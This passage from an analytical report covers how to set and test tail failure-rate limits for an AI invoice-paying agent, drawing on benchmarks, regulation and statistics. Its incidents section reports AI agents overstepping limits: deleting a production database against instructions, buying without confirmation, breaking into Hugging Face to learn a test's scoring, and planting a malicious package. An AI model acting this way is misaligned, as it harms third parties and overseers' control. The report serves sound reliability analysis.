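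The deployer shouldn't accept the limits as they stand. It could keep all three tiers and add a limit on the average loss, say $1 per invoice. An agent at all three tier limits, with the typical losses above, would slightly exceed $1. The deployer also needs to cap the size of any single loss, which requires restrictions outside the model.

### The mathematics of tail limits

Let L be the loss on one randomly chosen task. The most complete requirement sets a limit for every size of loss:

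P(L > x) ≤ G(x) for every amount x

Here G is a curve that the deployer chooses, and it falls as x grows. Tiers are a stepped version of this curve. For the invoice agent, at most 1 in 100 tasks may lose any money, at most 1 in 10,000 may lose more than $999.99, and at most 1 in 10 million may lose more than $100,000.

This differs slightly from setting limits on separate classes, because a $5,000 loss now counts towards both the limit on all losses and the limit on serious losses. This closes a small loophole in separate classes, where an agent just over its limit on minor losses could get back under it by making some of them larger, if it had room under its limit on serious losses.

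Steps are easy to apply but leave a lot of slack. A smooth curve through the limits at $1,000 and $100,000 is

G(x) = 10⁻⁴ × (x ÷ 1,000)^(−1.5)

It would permit losses above $10,000 on about 1 in 316,000 tasks, or about 12 a year, compared with 365 a year under the tiers. A deployer can get some of this benefit by adding another step at $10,000.

The **expected loss** is the average loss over all tasks, and it equals the area under the curve of P(L > x). If every loss were as likely as the tiers permit, the area between $1,000 and $100,000 would be $9.90 per task. Under the smooth curve, the entire area above $1,000 is $0.20 per task.

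A **quantile limit** sets a maximum loss that a given share of tasks must stay within. The 99.9% quantile is the smallest amount x for which at least 99.9% of tasks lose x or less. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk.

The **conditional value at risk** is the mean loss in the worst share of tasks. For a worst share s, it is

CVaR = (1 ÷ s) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − s to u = 1

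where q(u) is the u-quantile of the loss. In practice, the deployer sorts the tasks by loss, takes the worst 0.1% and averages them.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate how much the choice matters. Agent A loses $1,000 on 1% of tasks, while Agent B loses $1 million on 1 task in 100,000. Neither loses anything on its other tasks.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per task | $10 | $10 |
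| 99.9% quantile | $1,000 | $0 |
| Mean loss in the worst 0.1% of tasks | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% of tasks | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Compared with the invoice agent's tiers | 100 times the serious limit | 100 times the severe limit |

The two agents have the same expected loss. The 99.9% quantile ranks B as safer, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about large losses. B loses nothing on 99.999% of tasks, so the quantile doesn't reflect its failures. The mean over the worst 0.1% of tasks includes them. In 100,000 tasks, the worst 0.1% is 100 tasks. A loses $1,000 on each of these, while B loses $1 million on one and nothing on the other 99, for an average of $10,000.

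Conditional value at risk still depends on the share of worst outcomes it averages. At 1%, A and B look identical again, so a deployer has to choose a share close to the failure rate it is worried about.

Capping this measure also limits the chance of a large loss. If the mean loss in the worst share s of tasks is at most c, then the chance of a loss above x is at most s × c ÷ x, for any x of at least c. For example, capping the mean of the worst 0.1% at $1,000 keeps losses above $1 million to at most 1 in a million tasks. To guarantee the invoice agent's severe limit with such a cap, the deployer would have to set it at $10. An agent at its serious limit would exceed that cap even if each serious loss were only $1,000, so a separate severe tier is simpler.

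Agents A and B also have different-looking records, even though their average losses are equal. Suppose a small company gives each agent 10,000 invoices a year. Agent A costs the company about $100,000 every year. Agent B has about a 90% chance of a year without any loss, so the company might conclude that B is perfect until B costs it $1 million.

Averages with a capped severity scale have a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its mean severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. One high-severity violation in 1,000 tasks and four low-severity ones in 1,000 both give a score of 0.999. This score weights a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one, while the invoice agent's limits require severe failures to be 100,000 times rarer than minor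 ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, which makes more sense than trading it against other scores.

Tiers work best as the main requirement because staff can classify an incident on the day it happens, without redoing a calculation over the whole distribution. The average-loss limit restricts the leeway within each tier. Conditional value at risk is more useful for comparing two agents before choosing one.

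### Fixing the limit before the test

A deployer that sets its limit after seeing the test results can choose one that its agent already meets. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose preventing this by splitting certification into two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations over which it must hold, ε. In the second, the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

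They argue that engineering can't determine δ, because it reflects how much harm society will accept. They compare it to speed limits, which societies set knowing that some drivers within the limit will still crash. They want the authority to publish δ and the reasons for it so that the people affected can contest it.

The second stage uses RoMA, a method for systems that sort inputs into categories. RoMA makes many random variations of one input and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each one. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to those scores and uses it to calculate the probability that the system chooses a wrong answer. An extension averages the result over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

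This part is much less convincing for agents. When researchers applied RoMA to language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of true values around 94%, but that margin is 17 times the invoice agent's serious limit. The method also needs a list of possible answers with a confidence for each, which an agent that takes 50 actions to pay a bill doesn't produce.

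Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. They divide that allowance among sun glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and don't certify a real system. With the statistical bound they use, certifying a probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than 10¹⁸ samples.

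None of this undermines the first stage, which the invoice agent's deployer can adopt without an outside authority. The board can sign the limits before the test team starts work, and the deployer can record any later change and the reason for it. Levy and Perl would probably consider that insufficient, since they want someone other than the developer to set δ. The board seems a reasonable choice for losses that fall on the deployer itself, but it is a weaker one for harm to suppliers.

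### What law, standards and insurers require

No authority has yet set δ for agents in general. Levy and Perl find no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk management framework or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour applies only to automated vehicles.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are expected to choose their own thresholds. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They must also reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which the article doesn't define.

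After a 2026 amendment, these obligations start in December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and in August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A summary of Annex III by the software consultancy INNOQ lists areas such as employment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not paying suppliers, so the invoice agent would probably fall outside these rules.

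The draft standard *AI Risk Management*, which should help providers comply with the Act, also lets them choose the numbers. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but excludes risks that organisations themselves face, which account for most of the invoice agent's losses. European standards bodies began consulting on the draft in May 2026, so its text may change.

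Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate EU code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms, but they may express these estimates in words such as "moderate". They also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. A tier could be the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The tiers don't have to specify how often the model makes serious mistakes in ordinary work.

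Developers' frameworks use similar tiers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" and didn't define the term. A capability threshold can sensibly trigger extra safeguards, but the invoice agent's deployer can't derive a failure rate from it.

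Insurers have a financial reason to care how often agents fail. Fortune (2025) reported on AIUC, a start-up whose auditors try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously. According to the report, AIUC prices its insurance by how safe the system is. Armilla AI (2026) announced liability cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. This caps the insurer's payout but doesn't limit how often an agent may fail.

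One condition of cover does depend on performance. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot error if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. A deployer that has written down its expected failure rates would find such a claim easier to argue. The deployer may also have to prove who was at fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes likely disputes in which a customer blames the agent's developer and the developer blames the customer's configuration.

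### Do the numbers give false precision?

A limit is a decision, so a deployer can set it at "1 in 10 million" before anyone has measured anything. A speed limit of 50 km/h is just as precise on a road where nobody has ever checked a driver's speed. This partly answers the objection that the figure looks like a measurement. The precision is false when a deployer reports that its agent meets the limit but has only a few thousand tests to support the statement.

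Describing limits in words is no safer than using numbers, because two managers can agree that severe failures should be "very rare" while one imagines one a month and the other one a century. Writing the limit for serious failures as a number also made it clear that it permits 365 failures a year, which words would have hidden.

The objection is stronger for harms that are hard to count. A deployer can add up overpayments, but a supplier's loss of privacy has no obvious size, and the requirement's threshold of 100 suppliers is arbitrary. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis handles such harms poorly. Managers may watch the dollar limits because they have data for them, and neglect the other limits.

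Numbers can also make people overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and organisations could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

The deployer can reduce these risks by setting limits in powers of ten, which don't imply more precision than anyone has. It can also record the state of the evidence next to each limit. Before launch, the invoice agent's entries might be "tested" for minor failures and "not shown" for severe ones.

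### Absolute limits or a comparison with people?

The deployer might reasonably question holding an agent to a limit that its clerks never had to meet. Suppose the clerks made a serious error on 1 in 5,000 invoices, which would be 730 a year at the same volume. An agent at its limit of 365 would halve that number, so rejecting it would leave the company worse off. European transport regulation makes a similar comparison under a principle called GAMAB, which allows a new system to add no more risk than the best existing one.

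A fair comparison needs the clerks' error rate on the same mix of invoices, which few companies are likely to have recorded. It also has to account for errors that occur together, because 20 copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same morning, which 20 clerks rarely do.

Severe failures are too rare for this comparison. If the clerks had one in ten years at the current volume, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 6.5 million to 1 in 1.4 billion, so the deployer couldn't tell whether its limit of 1 in 10 million is stricter or laxer than human performance.

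Baselines can also move. Ziosi and colleagues report that some AI developers compare a new model's risk with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks fine while the absolute risk keeps growing. If the invoice agent's deployer accepted each new model that was at most 10% worse than the last, the failure rate could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten updates. A company that no longer employs clerks also can't remeasure its human baseline.

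For minor and serious failures, the deployer should measure the clerks' failure rate before replacing them, then hold the agent to that rate or the absolute limit, whichever is stricter. If the agent fails less often than the clerks but exceeds the absolute limit, the board can approve it for a fixed period, as long as the board records an exception and leaves the limit unchanged. For severe failures, the deployer can use only the absolute limit.

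## How often do current agents fail, and how badly?

Researchers can measure failures that affect one task in ten or one in a hundred, roughly the range of the invoice agent's minor limit. Their tests are far too small to measure the serious limit of 1 in 10,000. For severe failures, the main public evidence is a handful of incidents, rarely with a count of the tasks that went well.

### The Princeton study

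Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds in a test database. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover today's leading models.

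Their protocol ran each task five times under identical conditions, then repeated the tasks with instructions rephrased in the casual, error-prone style of real users, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in a changed format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the records for rule violations and graded their severity.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives these results, averaged over the two sets of tasks:

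| Measure | Meaning | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tasks completed | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Share of accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Share of accuracy kept when instructions are rephrased | 0.76 | 0.96 |
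| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success got higher confidence than a failure (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | Share of runs with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and least accurate model, scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other models.

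Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. For example, the invoice agent might check a supplier's account number before making the payment on one run and after it on the next.

The high scores for handling faults are less reassuring than they look. The test triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries those calls itself, up to three times, so only about 2% of calls end in an error that reaches the agent. The pseudocode also returns a fault instead of carrying out the action, so the agent never faces the case UndoBench tests, where an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost.

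Rephrasing requests hurt performance more than technical faults did. An agent with a prompt robustness of 0.76 loses about a quarter of its accuracy when users word the same request differently. Suppliers also write in different styles, so the invoice agent's deployer should test it with real bills and emails, including ones with typing errors.

Newer models are much better calibrated, but their confidence scores are still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. This limits how many errors the invoice agent can catch by referring bills to a clerk, since it may refer at most 5% of them. Suppose it refers the bills it is least confident about, and its confidence scores for bills it handled correctly and incorrectly follow two bell curves of equal width. With the best discrimination in the table, 0.75, the clerk would see only about a quarter of the agent's errors.

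Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. Their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, is 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.87 for the best agent. That gain can also be read as large, since the distance from a perfect score has fallen by more than half. The results on GAIA alone support their conclusion more strongly, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors.

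Rabanser and colleagues accept that 100% accuracy would make an agent reliable, because an agent that never fails is also consistent. Below 100%, agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they always fail on the same bills. If an agent does, a deployer could route those bills to a clerk.

### What the safety score hides

The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to what the invoice agent's deployer fears. Other violations included unauthorised changes to bookings and skipped identity checks. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Provider* (for Google's models) give enough detail to work out how many runs broke a rule:

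| Model | Accuracy | Runs with a violation, out of 78 | Mean severity of violations | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 4 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages, which fit 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the 130 that five runs of each would make. For example, GPT-5.5's compliance of 0.936 is 73 out of 78 and doesn't match any whole number out of 130.

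The safety score subtracts the probability of a violation times the mean severity from 1, so GPT-5.5 gets 1 − (5 ÷ 78) × 0.60, or 0.96. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.99 with two low-severity violations. If it had instead had one violation of the highest severity, its score would still have rounded to 0.99.

GPT-5.5's mean severity of 0.60 implies that at least one of its five violations in 78 runs was of the highest severity, because the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the mean could not exceed 0.5 otherwise. GPT-5.2 must also have had at least one such violation. GPT-5.5 is much more accurate, but the difference between its five violations and GPT-5.2's four is too small to show which model is safer.

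GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. The agent broke a rule in about one run in 16, yet adding safety as an equal fourth part would raise its overall score from 0.89 to 0.90.

The severity grading is also more lenient than its labels suggest. The judge's instructions place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a 10-point scale and label it "high", but the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the maximum weight. Deployers that use this scale should check how it would grade their worst outcomes.

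The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and leaves out deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The judge is a language model that can make mistakes, and the study did not check the judge's safety verdicts against people's.

The researchers also found two problems in their own earlier work. Their first formula for outcome consistency scored every task with mixed results as zero. Using that formula, the February summary, *New Paper*, put consistency between 30% and 75%. The current figures are much higher, though the set of models has also changed. An audit also showed that agents could find GAIA's answers, for instance in copies posted online. The researchers fixed both problems before final publication. Such mistakes can shift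 a score by several percentage points, so a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 would be hard to defend with the same tools.

None of these figures is a failure rate in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. The invoice agent's deployer has written down all three, so it could use the same methods on a sample of its own invoices to get a failure rate for its agent.

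### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human would take to do the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance.

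To measure an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

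These estimates are rough even at 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. The longest 80% horizon in early 2026 was much shorter, at about 1 hour 10 minutes.

It is tempting to follow the curve further, to 99.99%. METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

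where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes give b ≈ 0.59. The 99% horizon would then be about 19 seconds, and the 99.99% horizon about 8 milliseconds. No human does a task in 8 milliseconds, so the second figure has no practical meaning. The same curve gives 95% success on a task that takes a person five minutes, a plausible time for an invoice, but METR's tasks are too different from paying bills for that to count as a forecast.

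The data can't support a figure of 99.99%. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, while an agent with that success rate would fail on average once in 10,000 runs. A few faulty tasks would also account for most of the measured failures. If one task in 200 were impossible because of a design mistake, a perfect agent would score 99.5%. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing even a 99% horizon. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method.

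The shape of the curve is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the curve from hours down to seconds means passing through this range, where task length predicts little about difficulty.

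Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at 95% or 99% success, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there. METR expects it to hold, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even if METR is right, the deployer would know only how fast reliability is improving, not how reliable agents are today. Progress may also be slower outside benchmarks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

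A 50% success rate also mixes tasks that an agent always fails with tasks that it sometimes fails. METR found that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Like average success rates, time horizons don't measure harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Paying invoices is often punishing, since one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger.

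### How often agents do harm in other tests

Rates of harmful action range from almost zero to more than half, mostly because the tests choose their cases differently.

| Test | Result | How the designers chose the cases |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | At most 2% of runs broke a rule, for any of the 15 agents | Research questions, with few chances to do damage |
| τ-bench, airline | 6% of GPT-5.5's runs broke a rule | Customer requests that test the airline's policies |
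| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 11.4% of runs met the goal and changed data without authority | Office tasks that leave room for such changes |
| UndoBench | 53% of trials repeated an action when agents simply retried | Only cases with a lost confirmation |
| *VeriHarm-Bench* | About 58% of tasks completed with unintended harm | Harmless coding requests that tend to cause side effects |

The GAIA row comes from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The last row is the share of tasks agents completed minus the share they completed without harm.

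None of these tests samples ordinary work, but the rates can still be useful if the deployer knows how often the risky situation arises. Suppose the bank's confirmation gets lost on 1 in 5,000 payments and the agent then pays again in 53% of cases. The agent would pay about 1 in 9,400 invoices twice. If each duplicate payment were worth more than $1,000, these alone would exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 for serious failures. The deployer can count lost confirmations in its bank records, but it would have to measure how often its own agent pays again after one.

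Developers also publish tests of their own models, often of deliberate misbehaviour rather than ordinary mistakes. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes tests designed to tempt a model into sabotaging safety monitoring, which it did not do. That result is reassuring about sabotage but does not help estimate how often the model would misread a bill.

### Four incidents

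In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. Under the invoice agent's rules, the failure's severity class would depend on the cost of the lost data before any recovery. For a company that runs on its database, that cost could easily exceed $100,000, which would make the failure severe. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of sessions in which the assistant had similar access, which does not appear to be public.

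Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing the severity of errors and rephrasing the instructions could have exposed this weakness before release. That is plausible if the assistant was prone to deleting databases. But if it did so once in 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing a deletion in 500 test runs would have been only about 0.5%.

The second incident was minor by comparison. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking the user, a Washington Post columnist, to confirm the purchase. Again, calculating a failure rate would require the number of shopping tasks Operator had handled, which a newspaper column can't provide.

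In the third incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

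This case exposes a gap in the invoice agent's rules. They cover lost money, leaked bank details and injury, so a break-in that causes none of these would count as "a broken rule with no loss", a minor failure. Few boards would accept that, so the deployer should add any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems to the severe class. The costs to OpenAI may also be large. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state had gone to court over the attack.

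The break-in also shows how much a failure rate depends on the exposure unit. The rate per agent is 58% (700 of 1,200), but the agents influenced each other, so their failures were far from independent. It is more sensible to count the break-in as one failed test among an unknown number of similar tests.

For the fourth case, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one of them, a model placed a malicious package in a public software repository. All four would count as severe under the added rule. The number of comparable test runs does not appear to be public, and a failure rate from security tests would not carry over to an agent that pays bills, because the work is so different.

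Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. In tail-requirement terms, the tests had left their operating domain without anyone noticing. The invoice agent could fail in the same way if someone connected its test version to the live bank account, and a failure rate measured in the test environment would not account for that mistake.

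## How many tests does a failure-rate claim need?

Suppose the invoice agent's deployer builds a test environment with no connection to the bank and fills it with invoices drawn at random from the operating domain. If the agent fails on each invoice independently with probability p, the chance that it handles n invoices without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, this chance may be at most 5% for an agent at the limit, so the test needs

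(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The number of tests is therefore roughly 3 ÷ p, which statisticians know as the rule of three. For each of the agent's limits, counting only failures of that class, it comes to:

| Severity class | Limit | Failure-free invoices needed | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
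| Minor | 1 in 100 | 299 | 43 minutes |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 days |
| Severe | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 8.2 years |

The cost of testing depends on the price of each run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, puts a complex run at $5 to $15, but its 7,605 trials in three scenarios that were simpler to run cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At 3 cents a run, testing would cost about $900 for the serious tier and $900,000 for the severe tier. At $5 a run, it would cost $150,000 and $150 million. If a typical severe loss is $500,000, even the $900,000 test costs about as much as five years of severe losses at the allowed limit.

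### Allowing some failures

A zero-failure test is the shortest test that can support the claim, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a 26% chance of failing the test. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

The deployer can decide in advance to tolerate one or two failures and run more trials to compensate:

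| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Trials for the serious tier | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ p | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ p | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ p | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

In every row, an agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. For the serious tier, the longer tests take only a few more days of invoices, so the deployer should probably allow two failures. For the severe tier, allowing one failure lengthens the test from 8.2 years to 13.

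A deployer can also work backwards from a finished test to the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible. The exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have a probability of 5%:

P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = 0.05, for n trials at rate u

With no failures, this becomes u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure test solved for the rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to decide whether to accept a control program whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. It accepts the program only if the upper bound, not the observed rate, is within the limit.

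Suppose the agent makes five serious errors in 100,000 test invoices. The observed rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, but the upper bound is about 1 in 9,500, so the agent doesn't pass. With four errors, the upper bound would be about 1 in 10,900, so the agent would pass. The usual plus-or-minus formula doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures, even after only ten payments.

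A deployer can test two tiers with one sample. If it runs 29,956 invoices for the serious tier, it can count minor failures in the same run and accept up to about 270 of them. If the run also contains no severe failures, the deployer can claim only that the severe rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the severe limit.

### Stopping early without cheating

Suppose the deployer plans a zero-failure test of 29,956 invoices, sees one serious failure, and extends the test to 47,400 invoices in the hope of seeing no more. Either length is valid if the deployer chooses it beforehand. Choosing after seeing the result gives an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The probability rises much further if the deployer changes a harmless word in the instructions after every failed test and starts over.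 The same agent then has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

A sequential test lets the deployer look at the results after every invoice and still keep the 5% guarantee. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s, and Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. It compares two specific failure rates, for instance a good agent's rate of 1 in 100,000 and the serious limit of 1 in 10,000. The deployer keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under each:

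1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Each invoice without a serious failure multiplies it by about 1.00009, because such an invoice is slightly more probable from the good agent.
3. Each serious failure divides it by 10.
4. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

With no failures, the agent passes after about 33,300 invoices. One failure along the way delays this to about 58,900, and the agent fails the test if two failures occur within the first 17,900. If the agent's true failure rate is at the limit, the ratio reaches 20 in at most one test out of 20, however long the test runs, so the deployer can safely check the ratio after every result. If the money runs out while the ratio is between the two thresholds, the verdict is "inconclusive", which a deployer should not treat as a pass.

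An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would need roughly 40,000 invoices on average, compared with 63,000 for the fixed test that allows two failures. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fails the test after about 2,000 invoices.

Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 78% of trials, but for detecting that an agent has become worse after an update. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes only about 100 trials even before any saving. When the requirement is a low limit p on the failure rate, no stopping rule based on counting failures can pass an agent in fewer than about 3 ÷ p trials, because an agent that fails at exactly that rate would too often complete a shorter test without a failure.

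### Where testing alone runs out

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

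Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and the invoice agent fits it well. If a test invoice takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent could process 30 million invoices in three weeks. But they also point out that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. At one invoice a minute, this would take a clerk about 250 years of full-time work.

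Developers can't avoid lengthy testing by fixing each fault it reveals and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input over six rounds of fixes. Their fitted curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Fixes can also introduce new faults, so a deployer who changes the agent after a failure can't simply add new tests to the earlier count.

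The other shortcut is to multiply two failure rates. Suppose the agent prepares a severely wrong payment on 1 in 10,000 invoices, and a second model that checks payments misses 1 in 1,000 of these. The product is 1 in 10 million, which equals the severe limit, and the deployer could apparently establish the two rates with tests of about 30,000 and 3,000 cases.

This works only if the checker is no more likely to fail on payments the agent gets wrong than on other payments. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain how this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others,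 so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Ruling out a joint failure rate above 1 in 10 million by direct testing would again require 30 million invoices.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a system should expect after watching it run for a time t without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives a further time s is

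t ÷ (t + s)

After one year without a severe loss, the invoice agent's deployer would have a 50% chance of a second such year and a 27% chance of going another 1,000 days without one. An observer can be more confident only with other evidence, such as the record of similar systems, and most of the confidence then has to come from that evidence. In one example, 1,000 hours of testing supports a typical failure-free run of a million hours only for an observer who more or less believed that figure already.

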